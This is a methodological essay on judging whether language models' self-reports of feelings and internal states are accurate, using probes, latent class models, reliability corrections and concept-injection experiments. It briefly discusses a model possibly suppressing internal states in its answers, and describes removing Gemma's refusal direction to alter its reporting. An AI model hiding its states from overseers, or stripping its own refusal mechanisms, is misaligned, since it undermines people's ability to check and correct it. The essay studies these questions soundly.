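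The independence model underestimated the accuracy of culture, the test whose errors were independent. This probably happened because some infected people tested negative on all four blood tests, so the model classified them as uninfected and treated their positive cultures as false alarms. Combining four similar probes with one self-report could lead to the same mistake. If the self-report correctly detected a state that all four probes missed, the analysis would count the self-report as wrong.

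It is difficult to tell from the data which tests make dependent errors. In 2024 simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, checks of fit usually flagged the wrong pair. In one example, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, but tests 1 and 2 made dependent errors in infected people, which raised their agreement from 82% to 87%. A model that assumed independent errors predicted 86% agreement for this pair, but only by distorting its other estimates. It predicted 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, when the true figure was 82%. The larger mismatch was therefore between tests 3 and 4, even though their errors were independent.

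The checks worked in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. Larger samples didn't remove the bias. Across all settings, the 95% intervals for the sensitivities of tests 1 and 2 contained the true values only about 18% of the time, and with 5,000 people the figure fell to about 5%.

In their 2026 study, Okkaoglu and colleagues tested what happens when researchers do know which tests are dependent. They simulated data from covariance, random-effect and log-linear models, based on real or realistic sets of tests, and fitted log-linear models to all the data. In most settings, the log-linear models were much less biased than models that assume independence. But for five childhood tuberculosis tests, even the correct model overestimated two sensitivities by about 0.07 with 2,000 patients, though the bias was smaller with 5,000.

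They also tried including every possible interaction, with priors that pull small interactions towards zero. In the simplest setting, with 2,000 people, this model always found the one dependent pair, but it also flagged independent pairs 13% to 17% of the time. In the most complex setting, it found only 13% to 15% of the true interactions. With 5,000 people, about half of the fits in that setting failed to converge on stable estimates.

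### When the fit can't choose

Fitting several models of dependence and keeping the one that matches the data best can fail. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that estimates of accuracy depend on the assumed dependence, but models with different dependence can fit almost equally well. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, it is generally nearly impossible to tell the competing models apart.

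This is possible because the same pattern of results can hide different splits between present and absent cases, as in the earlier invented examples. Keddie and colleagues' reanalysis of 320 patients with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, shows how far the estimates can move:

| Where the four blood tests have dependent errors | Sensitivity of culture | Specificity of one blood test |
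|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 61% | 87% |
| In infected people | 60% | 84% |
| In uninfected people | 74% | 75% |
| In both groups | 67% | 76% |

The model with dependence in both groups predicted the data best, but the two with dependence in only one group did almost as well. Their estimates of the culture's sensitivity, across all three models, ranged from 60% to 74%. Keddie and colleagues reasonably recommend allowing for dependence even when it is uncertain, but doing so doesn't establish which kind is present.

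Knowing the true state of a few cases can help more than modelling dependence better. In a follow-up described by the NIH, Albert and Dodd found that even a small percentage of gold-standard results made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence. Zhang and Martinez revealed the labels of 10% of their items. Where J was positive, the average error in prevalence fell from 0.12 to 0.03, but the model became no better at classifying the remaining items. Their labelled items also had nearly the same mix of true states as the full set, which a random sample wouldn't guarantee.

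### Bounds without independence

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* more cautiously allows any dependence between repeated answers and reports the full range of values that remain possible. Without further information, this range is useless. Suppose a researcher asks about 1,000 prompts ten times each, and gets ten positive answers for 380 prompts and none for the other 620. The self-reports could be perfectly accurate, with a prevalence of 38%. They could also have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, with every mistake repeated all ten times and a prevalence of 30%. Or they could be unrelated to the state, in which case any prevalence from 0% to 100% would fit.

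*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves that this last explanation is always available, however many answers or models the researcher uses. The pattern of answers can be the same whether or not the state is present. Assuming that positive cases produce at least as many positive answers as negative cases do doesn't help, because this allows the two to be equal. The beta-binomial model avoids the problem only by assuming a particular distribution for how items differ.

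Calibration narrows the possible range of the prevalence π. Suppose validation data show that a measure's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, and that it is positive in a share m of all cases. True positives make up at least π × a of all cases, so π can't exceed m/a. False positives make up at most (1 − π) × (1 − b), so π must be at least (m + b − 1)/b.

The paper applies this to 1,000 texts, 65.0% of which experts judged toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of them, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. Taking these as the minimum sensitivity and specificity gives a prevalence between 49.7% and 70.7%. Using their lower confidence limits instead, to allow for sampling error, widens the range to 46.8–74.4%. Adding the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 doesn't narrow either range. Recording only how many models flagged each text, not which ones, widens the first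 range to 34.8–73.1%, so researchers should store each measure's result separately.

Similar reasoning gives bounds on a report's accuracy. In the earlier example of a probe with known error rates, the probe detected 160 of the 200 real cases and missed 40. The report was positive in 152 of the 240 probe-positive trials and 108 of the 760 probe-negative ones.

The correction, which assumes independence, put the report's sensitivity at 0.90. Without that assumption, it is possible that all 88 trials with a positive probe and a negative report were real cases, and that none of the trials with a negative probe and a positive report were. The report would then have detected only 72 of the 200 cases. At the other extreme, it could have detected 152 of the cases that the probe detected and all 40 that the probe missed. Its sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.96, even though the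 probe's error rates are known exactly.

If the researcher assumes only that the covariances aren't negative, the upper limit falls to 0.90. The corrected estimate is then the highest sensitivity the self-report could have, and any shared errors would mean that its true sensitivity is lower.

### Measures that would add information

Khalaf and colleagues define the accuracy ceiling for a fixed set of classifiers as the highest accuracy that any rule for combining their outputs could achieve. Another measure can raise this ceiling only if it carries information about the target state that the others lack.

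Two probes fitted to the same labels usually provide much the same information because they use activations from the same run and anything wrong with the labels affects both. If the labels record whether researchers told the model to be happy or sad, both probes may learn to detect a happy style of writing. Using another layer or fitting method doesn't correct the labels. In Natarajan and colleagues' sweep of deception probes, the layer mattered far less than the instructions used to create the training examples.

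A second probe can still help detect errors. Kaiser and Enderby's logistic and mass-mean classifiers were trained on the same questions but gave very different readings under the forced "Yes" prompt, so at least one had to be wrong. Agreement between them would have been much weaker evidence that both were right.

A second probe would be more informative if it were trained on states produced in another way, such as by events in a story or game instead of direct instructions, because the two probes would be less likely to mistake the same feature of the prompt for the state. Behaviour that doesn't depend on the model describing itself could add more information. Another language model's judgement would add less, because that model has access only to the text, which may already cause errors in both the report and the probe.

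Researchers can test whether a new measure is redundant if they know the state in some trials. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* recommends calculating the correlation between measures separately for trials with the state present and trials with it absent. A high correlation means the new measure mostly repeats the old one's errors. It also suggests removing each measure in turn to see how far the bounds move. In the toxicity example, removing GPT-4 widens the range to 39.1–73.0%, while removing either of the other models changes nothing.

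## Numerical ratings of feeling compared with emotion probes

The latent class models described so far need yes-or-no results, but many self-reports are ratings and most probes produce a score. Turning both into yes or no with a cut-off discards most of the detail. Researchers who keep the numbers treat the target state S as an amount, such as how good or bad the language model feels, and usually report a correlation. A correlation is 1 if two quantities rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they have no such relationship, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

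A correlation can't show whether either measure is consistently too high or too low. If training taught a model to rate its mood two points too high in every conversation, the correlation between its ratings and its true mood would stay the same.

### Anthropic's welfare interviews

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. It compares the model's ratings of its own sentiment with emotion probes. Anthropic wrote 41 questions about the model's circumstances, on topics such as consciousness, the ability to end conversations and the retirement of old models. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, interviewed Mythos 5 about 40 times on each question, varying its own style, persona and follow-up questions. For questions about something potentially negative, Mythos 5 also had to rate its sentiment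 from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), with 4 as neutral.

The average rating was 4.51, about half a point from neutral. Ratings differed by more than that, 0.85 points, between interviewers who led the model in a positive direction and those who led it in a negative one. In nearly all of its answers, Mythos 5 said it could not verify whether its introspection had any access to its underlying states, and it repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against its internals.

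Anthropic compared a Claude model's numerical ratings of feeling with 57 probes, each for one emotion. It read the probes at the token that opens the turn in which the model gives its rating. For each probe, it then calculated a rank correlation, which compares the order of the interviews by rating with their order by probe score. The strongest positive correlation was 0.40, for "refreshed", and the correlation for "exasperated" was −0.37. Positive emotions generally went with higher ratings and negative emotions with lower ones. Other Claude models showed correlations of similar size.

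Anthropic interprets these figures cautiously. It has evidence that the emotion representations influence the model's behaviour, but they also respond to the surface meaning of the text. For example, the probe readings became more positive when Anthropic added a line saying that the questions came from its model welfare team.

It also examined the interviews in which ratings and probes differed most, and found no clear cases of a model suppressing an internal state in its answers. But this check, like discrepancy analysis in medicine, misses errors that the two measures share.

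Later system cards add little to this comparison. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model's self-rated sentiment is among the highest and most consistent of any model Anthropic has evaluated. Its table of contents lists no section on emotion probes in the interviews. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1's self-rated sentiment is in line with that of other recent models.

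### The largest of 57 correlations

The correlation of 0.40 is the largest among the 57 probes, so it probably overstates how well a typical probe, or even that one, matches the ratings. If all 57 probes had a true correlation of 0.30 with the ratings, and each estimate had an independent standard error of 0.05, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.41.

The correlation of 0.40 could be entirely due to chance if few of the observations are independent. If no probe were related to the ratings, the largest of 57 independent correlations would typically have a size of about 2.5/√(n − 1), where n is the number of independent observations. For 1,000 independent interviews, that is 0.08, far below 0.40. But interviews on the same question are likely to resemble each other. If nearly all the variation in ratings came from differences between the questions, n would be at most 41, and the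 largest chance correlation would typically be 0.40.

The true n must lie between these extremes. The signs of the correlations are evidence against pure chance, since positive and negative emotions wouldn't separate so cleanly by chance. The similar results for other models are weaker evidence, because all the models answered the same questions. If a question about abusive users lowers both the rating and the readings of positive emotions in one model, it will probably do so in every model.

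A researcher could get a fair estimate for one probe by choosing it using half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, much as Natarajan and colleagues did with deception probes. The split has to be by question, because if interviews on the same question ended up in both halves, a probe that responded to the topic would do well in both.

### Correcting for unreliability

A correlation of 0.40 could also be too low, because random noise in either measure weakens it. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this. It treats each measure as the sum of a stable part, T, and a random error, e:

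R = T(R) + e(R) and P = T(P) + e(P)

A measure's reliability, written rel, is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part. A rating with a reliability of 0.6 would correlate at 0.6 with a repeat of itself, if the repeat had fresh errors. If the errors in R and P are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add to the variance of the two measures but contribute nothing to the covariance between them. The observed correlation is therefore

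r(R, P) = r(T(R), T(P)) × √(rel(R) × rel(P))

Dividing by the square root gives the correlation between the stable parts. If the rating in Anthropic's interviews had a reliability of 0.6 and the probe 0.7, the corrected value would be 0.40/√0.42, or 0.62. If both had a reliability of 0.9, it would be 0.44. (The correction was designed for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for rank correlations.)

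So the same 0.40 could mean a fairly strong relationship measured noisily or a weaker one measured well, and researchers would have to measure both reliabilities to know which. Anthropic had a language model score how similar the positions in repeated interviews were (7.55 out of 10 for Mythos 5), but this measure of consistency isn't a reliability in this sense.

A measure's reliability depends on both its errors and how much the cases differ. Suppose a rating's random error has a standard deviation of half a point. If the stable parts of the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point across interviews, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80. If their standard deviation is only half a point, the reliability is 0.50. A reliability estimate from conversations designed to provoke strong feelings would therefore be too high for ordinary conversations.

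Researchers also have to decide what counts as a repeat. If they compute an expected rating from the probabilities of the digits, the same prompt gives the same rating every time, so the rating's reliability across identical repeats is perfect. Its reliability would be lower across different wordings of the question, and lower still across different interviewers. The correction removes only error that varies between the repeats.

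Errors that the two measures share do more damage. Take reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 again, and suppose that the random errors in the rating and the probe correlate at 0.5, perhaps because the interviewer's tone affects both. The shared errors then contribute

0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.3) = 0.17

to the observed correlation. Only 0.23 of the 0.40 comes from the stable parts, and their true correlation is 0.23/0.65, or 0.35. The correction gives 0.62 because it divides the whole 0.40, including the part that came from errors.

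Even a perfect correction would give only the correlation between the stable parts of the two measures, and those parts may not reflect the target state. For example, if both measures reliably follow the wording of the text, the corrected correlation will be high whatever the model's mood. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, an essay on the welfare of an earlier Claude model, warns of another way this could happen. A developer that relies on self-reports and emotion representations to assess welfare may end up optimizing both of them instead of welfare, and both would then reliably make the model look content.

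### A third measure and the one-factor model

With a third measure, researchers can estimate how much of each measure reflects something common to all three, without knowing any reliability in advance. Suppose B is a behavioural measure, such as how soon a model ends a conversation when it has that option. The one-factor model assumes that one unobserved quantity, F, explains all the correlations between R, P and B. If we rescale every variable to have a variance of 1, then

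R = λ(R) × F + e(R)

and P and B have equations of the same form. The number λ(R), called the loading of R, is the correlation between R and F. Its square is the share of the rating's variance that comes from F. If the three error terms are independent, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings:

r(RP) = λ(R) × λ(P), r(RB) = λ(R) × λ(B), r(PB) = λ(P) × λ(B)

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes the loadings of the probe and the behaviour:

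λ(R)² = r(RP) × r(RB) / r(PB)

For ratings, this is the counterpart of the latent class model with three tests, and Pepe and Janes's formula for a test's sensitivity contains the same ratio. If r(RP) and r(RB) are both 0.30 and r(PB) is 0.36, the squared loading of the report is 0.30 × 0.30/0.36, or 0.25. F would then account for a quarter of the variance in the ratings, and its correlation with them would be 0.50.

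The weakness is also the same. Suppose those loadings are correct and F is the target state, but the rating and the probe share errors that raise r(RP) from 0.30 to 0.50. The model then gives these estimates:

| Share of variance that comes from the state | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The self-report and the probe both appear much more accurate than they are, and the behaviour, whose errors are independent, now appears least accurate. With only three measures, there is again no spare correlation to test the fit. The formula is also unstable when the probe and the behaviour barely correlate, because a small sampling error in r(PB) can then double or halve the estimate for the report.

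### Strong tracking in the first version of a study

*Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, March 2026) reported much stronger correlations than Anthropic's. It studied four pairs of opposites: sad and happy (wellbeing), bored and interested (interest), distracted and focused (focus), and planning and impulsive (impulsivity). The main model, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, held 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user on everyday topics such as meal planning or a noisy neighbour. After each turn, Martorell asked for one rating from 0 to 9 in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

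The model's most probable digit was nearly useless as a rating. For focus and impulsivity, it was the same in all 40 conversations on most turns. Such a rating is perfectly repeatable but can't correlate with anything, because it doesn't vary. Martorell therefore used the expected rating, which is the average of all ten digits weighted by their probabilities.

The probe score was the average over the model's last response before it saw the rating question. Across all 400 turns, its rank correlation with the rating was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.96 for interest and 0.93 for wellbeing, but −0.23 for focus.

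Pooling the turns could have inflated these figures. Both the ratings of interest and the interest probe's scores rose during the conversations, and two quantities that rise over time will correlate even if they are unrelated. Martorell checked this by correlating ratings and probe scores across the 40 conversations at each turn separately. At the first turn, the correlations in the 3B model ranged from 0.26 for focus to 0.65 for impulsivity, so a shared trend can't have produced the whole result.

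Martorell reported that the match between self-report and probe improved with model size, from an average of 12% of variance explained in the 1B model to 61% in the 8B model. These averages leave out two cases in which steering along the probe moved the rating in the wrong direction. The analysis therefore used the self-report to help decide which probes were faulty. Dropping a faulty probe is sensible, but if the probe was right in one of these cases and the report was wrong, excluding that case removed evidence against the report.

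### The same study after a redesign

The current version, *Don't Ask*, reaches a very different conclusion. Martorell and Bianchi now find that the ratings say little about the probe's reading before the question. The two versions differ in several ways:

| | March version | *Don't Ask* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One main model, four others for comparison | Eight, with 1 to 27 billion parameters |
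| Conversations per model | 40, all on everyday topics | 100, including 40 on topics meant to bring out one end of a concept |
| When they read the probe | During the last response | Also before that response, after the question and at the next response |
| Main statistic | Rank correlation over pooled turns | Slope from a model that adjusts for the turn |
| Comparisons | Random directions | Also other probes, unemotional questions, and questions about the user |

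The slope is the change in the rating, in standard deviations (SD), associated with a one-SD rise in the probe. The table shows averages over the eight models. "Next response" means the point where the model starts its next ordinary reply in a conversation without the rating question.

| | Before the question | After the question | Next response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
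| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Among the pairs of model and concept with a positive, significant slope, the probe explains 2.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation when read before the question and 13.6% when read after it. Like picking the largest of 57 correlations, picking the significant results favours those that chance has inflated. Martorell and Bianchi therefore repeated the calculation for all 32 pairs, which gave 1.0% before the question and 8.4% after it.

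The results differ most from March in the 8B model. The March version reported correlations of 0.96 for interest and 0.93 for wellbeing, while *Don't Ask* reports slopes of 0.11 and 0.07. The adjustment for turns explains some of the difference in general, but probably not all of it. *Don't Ask* also gives correlations across conversations at a single turn, like those in the March version. At the first turn, before the question, they average 0.13 over all models and concepts, half the lowest of the four March figures for the 3B model.

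The wider range of models must explain part of that gap, and the new conversations and probes may explain more. The March probes used the plain difference between average activations, whereas those in *Don't Ask* also account for how much the activations vary. Whatever the cause, the match between ratings and probes was no longer near-perfect after a reasonable change of method, so one near-perfect match is weak evidence that a model can report its state.

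### Questions that move the probe

Asking for a rating changes the probe's score. The score after the emotional question differed from the score at the next ordinary response by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, fewer than 1 in 500 ordinary scores are that far from the average. Psychologists call this kind of effect reactivity, and have found in human studies that asking people about their mood alters it.

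The content of the question had little effect on the probe readings. Martorell and Bianchi also asked the model to rate the length or formality of the text, its feelings during the last response, and the state of "the assistant" or the user. All six questions moved each probe by a similar amount and, on average, in the same direction. The average changes were about −3 SD for wellbeing, −5 for interest, −1 for focus and +3 for impulsivity. Taken literally, these changes would mean that asking a model to rate a text's formality makes it unhappy, very bored and impulsive.

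A more mundane explanation is that the probes may partly detect that a short answer is coming. The rating question tells the model to output only a number. In the March version, the instructions used to create examples of boredom asked for minimal responses, and those for impulsivity favoured quick action over careful analysis. The rating question could therefore change the readings of probes built from these examples without changing the model's mood much.

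The average shift alone wouldn't weaken the correlation, since moving every score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. But the question also reorders the scores. For many combinations of model and concept, the reading after the question had little or no correlation with the reading at the next response. In LLaMA 3B, for example, this correlation was 0.18 for wellbeing, compared with 0.46 between readings at the start of successive ordinary responses.

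Some of the earlier state remains after the question is asked. The correlation between the rating and the probe reading taken after the question rose from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 over the last four turns. If the question erased everything before it, the correlation shouldn't depend on the length of the conversation.

How to interpret the ratings therefore depends on which moment S refers to. The question is about how the model feels "right now", so a rating that matches only the probe readings taken after the question could be an accurate report of a state that the question produced. To learn how the model was doing during the conversation, a researcher needs a report on an earlier state. Martorell and Bianchi tried to get one by asking how the model had felt while writing its last response. This raised the slope by 0.03 to 0.05 for interest, focus and impulsivity, and made no significant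 difference for wellbeing. No slope exceeded 0.11.

The probe may match the rating more closely after the question because it picks up the answer the model is about to give, rather than an emotional state. By then, the model's activations already carry information about what it will say. Anthropic notes that emotion representations at the start of a turn predict the emotions in the coming response. A classifier of default answers would correlate with self-reports about sentience in much the same way.

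Probe readings after unemotional questions fit this account. The question about length shifted the probe's reading about as much as the emotional question did, but the reading after it hardly predicted the emotional rating at the same turn. The slopes were 0.07 for wellbeing and 0.03 or less for the other concepts. The match between reading and rating is therefore specific to when the model is answering the emotional question.

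Anthropic's correlation of 0.40 comes from the same kind of reading, taken on the turn in which the model gives its rating. Claude Mythos 5 is far more capable than the models in *Don't Ask*, and its interviews are longer and more varied, so the paper's results may not apply to it. Even so, the 0.40 doesn't show that the rating reflects how the model was doing earlier in the interview. Anthropic could check this by reading the same probes on the turn before it asks for the rating, and on the rating turn with an ordinary question in place of the request.

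### Does a rating follow its own probe?

A rating of happiness should match a probe for happiness better than a probe for focus. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. A researcher measures several traits, each with several methods, and lists the correlations between all the measures. With four concepts and two methods (ratings and probes), there are eight measures and 28 correlations.

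Campbell and Fiske sorted the correlations by whether two measures share a trait, a method or both. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate strongly, which they called convergent validity, and more strongly than measures of different traits, which is discriminant validity. If ratings of two different traits correlate strongly, the rating method may be the cause, for example because the rater tends to give high numbers to everything.

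The results in *Don't Ask* fit into this scheme as follows. All the comparisons of ratings with probes use readings taken after the question.

| What the two measures share | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | Two readings of the wellbeing probe | Average correlation of 0.52 between successive ordinary responses |
| Trait only | Happiness rating and wellbeing probe | Median slope of 0.11 |
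| Method only | Happiness rating and focus rating | Average correlation of 0.23 for ratings and 0.02 for probes |
| Neither | Happiness rating and focus probe | Median slope of 0.13, ignoring signs |

The ratings do poorly by Campbell and Fiske's standards. The typical slope between a rating and the probe for the same concept is no larger than the slope between a rating and a probe for a different concept. Of the four probes, the rating followed the matching one most closely in only 9 of the 32 pairs of model and concept, and least closely in 10. In LLaMA 3B, for example, the focus rating had a slope of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe.

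With four probes to choose from, chance would put the right one first in 8 of 32 pairs. Martorell and Bianchi also ran a more sensitive test, in which the slope for a rating's own probe was on average 0.08 below the slope for the strongest of the other three. When they assigned the probes to concepts at random, the gap was 0.15. So the ratings track their own probes slightly better than chance would predict, but the difference is too small to justify treating a focus rating as a measure of focus.

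Different traits can be related in reality, so a correlation between them isn't always a fault of the method. Happy people tend to be more interested in what they are doing, and the same may be true of whatever these probes detect. The wellbeing and interest probes correlated at 0.52 before the question, and the two ratings correlated at 0.34.

The other pairs are harder to explain this way:

| Pair of concepts | Two ratings | Two probes before the question | Two probes after the question |
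|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing and interest | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Wellbeing and focus | 0.42 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Interest and focus | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
| Interest and impulsivity | 0.11 | −0.53 | −0.17 |

The ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rise and fall together, but the focus probe is almost unrelated to the other two probes before the question is asked. The simplest explanation is that the model forms one overall impression of the conversation and uses it for all three ratings. Similarity between the probes accounts for little of the pattern, since the angle between two probe directions explained only 3% of the variation in how strongly ratings followed the wrong probes.

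That impression may not be about the model. The slopes between its ratings of itself and its ratings of the user were 0.27 to 0.38, and those between its ratings of itself and its ratings of "the assistant" in the third person were 0.31 to 0.44. For interest, focus and impulsivity, the rating of the user predicted the self-report better than the model's own probe did, even after the question. For focus, the rating of the user also predicted it better than the rating of the assistant did. If the third-person question is another wording of the self-report, slopes this low would also suggest that the ratings aren't very reliable.

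Larger models did better in that their ratings of different concepts were less correlated and their ratings of themselves were more distinct from their ratings of the user. But their ratings were not consistently better at following the probe for the same concept. In the LLaMA family, the interest rating became much more specific to the interest probe as model size increased, while the other three ratings became less specific to theirs. No concept's rating gained a substantial match with the probe reading taken before the question.

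The one-factor model would also give misleading results if its measures shared a method. If a researcher entered the wellbeing, interest and focus ratings as three measures of the language model's mood, F would probably represent the overall impression common to the ratings rather than its mood, yet all three loadings would look acceptable. Separating a trait from a method requires data on at least two traits and at least two methods.

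Anthropic's interviews can't supply such a matrix, because they use 57 probes but only one rating. The opposite signs for positive and negative emotions suggest that the rating tracks whether feelings are good or bad. Separate ratings of calm, joy and sadness would show whether ratings can also track differences between specific emotions.

### Whether the probes are at fault

A weak match between ratings and probe scores can mean that the ratings are inaccurate, the probes are inaccurate, or both. Martorell and Bianchi have evidence that the probe scores aren't mostly noise. Scores taken at the start of one ordinary response and the start of the next correlated at 0.28 to 0.77, depending on the model and concept.

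Judging by these correlations, unreliability alone is unlikely to explain the weak match before the question. Suppose that the probe's reliability is 0.52, the average correlation over all 32 pairs, and that the rating's reliability is only 0.50. If we treat the slope for wellbeing as a correlation, Spearman's correction raises it from 0.11 to about 0.22. For the corrected value to reach 0.50, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be below 0.05.

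But a stable probe may be measuring something other than emotion. A conversation about burnout stays on that topic for ten turns, so a probe that detects gloomy subjects would also give similar readings from one response to the next. Stable readings also can't rule out that a probe mixes emotion with persona, style or other features, a possibility Martorell conceded in the March version.

Steering provides a different kind of evidence by testing whether the probe's direction affects the rating. When Martorell and Bianchi steered along the probe throughout the conversation, the question and the answer, the rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 pairs and in the opposite direction in 2. But random directions sometimes had effects just as large. In LLaMA 3B, the probe moved the rating more than all 20 random directions did for three concepts, but for wellbeing, 7 of the 20 had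 a larger effect than the probe. In LLaMA 1B, only the wellbeing probe had a larger effect than all the random directions.

The effect of steering on the rating depended on when it was applied. When Martorell and Bianchi steered LLaMA 3B only during the response that preceded the question, the probe's score on that response moved by 9 to 16 SD, but the rating changed by at most 0.05 points. Steering from the question onwards produced most of the full effect on the rating for every concept.

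This result is evidence against treating the rating as a report on the earlier state, but only if steering along the probe direction changes that state and not just the probe's score. If the probe detects only a gloomy style, steering wouldn't change the model's mood, and an unchanged rating would be accurate. Steering during the answer clearly changed the ratings, but steering a direction for style might do the same, since a model writing in a gloomy voice would presumably also rate its happiness lower.

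The faults could also differ between concepts. For focus and impulsivity, the average match between probes and ratings was weak even after the question, and in the March version some of these probes had already moved ratings the wrong way in the 1B and 8B models. Martorell suggested that instructions tuned for the 3B model might have produced poor probes in the others. For wellbeing and interest, the probes matched the ratings moderately well after the question but hardly at all before it. A poor probe alone wouldn't explain that difference, unless it was detecting the answer the model was about to give.

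## Injected concepts, where the experimenter sets the state

When a rating and a probe disagree, researchers can't look up the model's true state. They can avoid this problem by creating the state themselves. They inject a concept vector into the model's activations on some trials and not on others, and on every trial they ask the model whether it notices anything. S is 1 if they injected a vector and 0 if they didn't. They can then calculate the report's sensitivity and specificity without a probe.

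### Lindsey's injected thoughts

Lindsey ran this experiment on nine Claude models with 50 words. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before the question and continued while the model answered.

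Another Claude model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, affirmed that there was an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never reported detecting one.

The 20% measures detection and identification together, because an answer that notices the injection but names the wrong concept counts as a failure. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which matters if the state is rare. If a state were present in 5% of conversations, a sensitivity of 20% and a false alarm rate of 3% would make 74% of "yes" answers wrong.

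Lindsey tested whether the vectors just push the model towards "yes". Injecting them during unrelated questions whose answer is "no" produced no extra "yes" answers. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

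A vector can also affect an answer without the model reporting the injection. After experimenters injected a vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

Besides accuracy and grounding, Lindsey has two other criteria for introspection, internality and metacognitive representation. Internality requires the state to influence the report through the model's internal processing, not through text the model has already written. Otherwise, a model that keeps mentioning bread could read its own answer and conclude that it is thinking about bread. Metacognitive representation requires the model to register the state as a state before reporting it. A vector for "love" might make a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without any such recognition. Requiring the model to say "yes" first makes this explanation less likely,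 but Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence.

### Sham trials and d-prime

A report's sensitivity can rise just because the model becomes readier to say "yes". Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used two tools from psychology to deal with this. A sham trial goes through every step of the experiment, including the questions, but leaves the activations alone. D-prime then compares the share of "yes" answers on real interventions, H, with the share on sham trials, F:

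d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area below it. If each trial gives the model some amount of evidence that something changed, and the model says "yes" when that amount exceeds its cut-off, then d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence on real trials and on sham trials.

For example, a model with H = 69% and F = 31% has a d′ of 1. A more cautious model with the same evidence might have H = 16% and F = 2.3%, which also gives a d′ of 1. The two models are equally good at telling the trials apart, although their sensitivities and specificities are very different. A model that always says "yes" has a d′ of 0.

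This distinction affects how to read a result in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Macar, Yang and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma-3-27B's activations that produces refusals, on the theory that training to deny having thoughts suppresses detection. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. If the true false alarm rate was originally 0.1%, d′ was 1.85 before the change and 1.81 after it. The model may therefore have become much more likely to say "yes" without getting any better at detecting injections.

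Their second result is harder to explain this way. Training a single vector of constants into the model raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

### A report and a probe scored against the same truth

Ferrara scored both a self-report and a probe against a known truth, which researchers have rarely done. The study covered eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model worked on an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered its activations, for example by rescaling them, and then asked the model whether its computation had changed. The table gives the results for the two models with the most data.

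| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Report, AUROC (pairs of trials) | 0.5005 (7,570) | 0.5011 (3,646) |
| Probe at the altered layer, accuracy | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Probe at later layers, accuracy | 100% | 100% |

In the smaller comparison of all eight models, Qwen's and Mistral's reports were useless. Qwen's readable answers always said that nothing had changed, while Mistral's said that something had changed on 94.9% of real interventions and 89.5% of shams.

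The probe had an advantage because Ferrara fitted it to 144 labelled examples of this same disturbance and gave the models none. Its success shows that the information was available, but not that an untrained model should have known how to describe it. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report a similar disturbance. The copy answered correctly on all 100 interventions and all 100 shams, so the questions and scoring could register an accurate report.

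Qwen's stated confidence partly distinguished interventions from shams, which recording only its "yes" or "no" answers would have missed. Its confidence averaged 0.62 after an intervention and 0.86 after a sham, with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such estimates, so it may be somewhat inflated.

### What the sample sizes allow

The 11,216 pairs in the table make Ferrara's estimate precise enough to rule out, at the 95% level, an AUROC more than 0.11 percentage points above chance. But the pairs come from two models, one layer and at most 384 questions per model. The other six models contributed between 10 and 88 pairs each.

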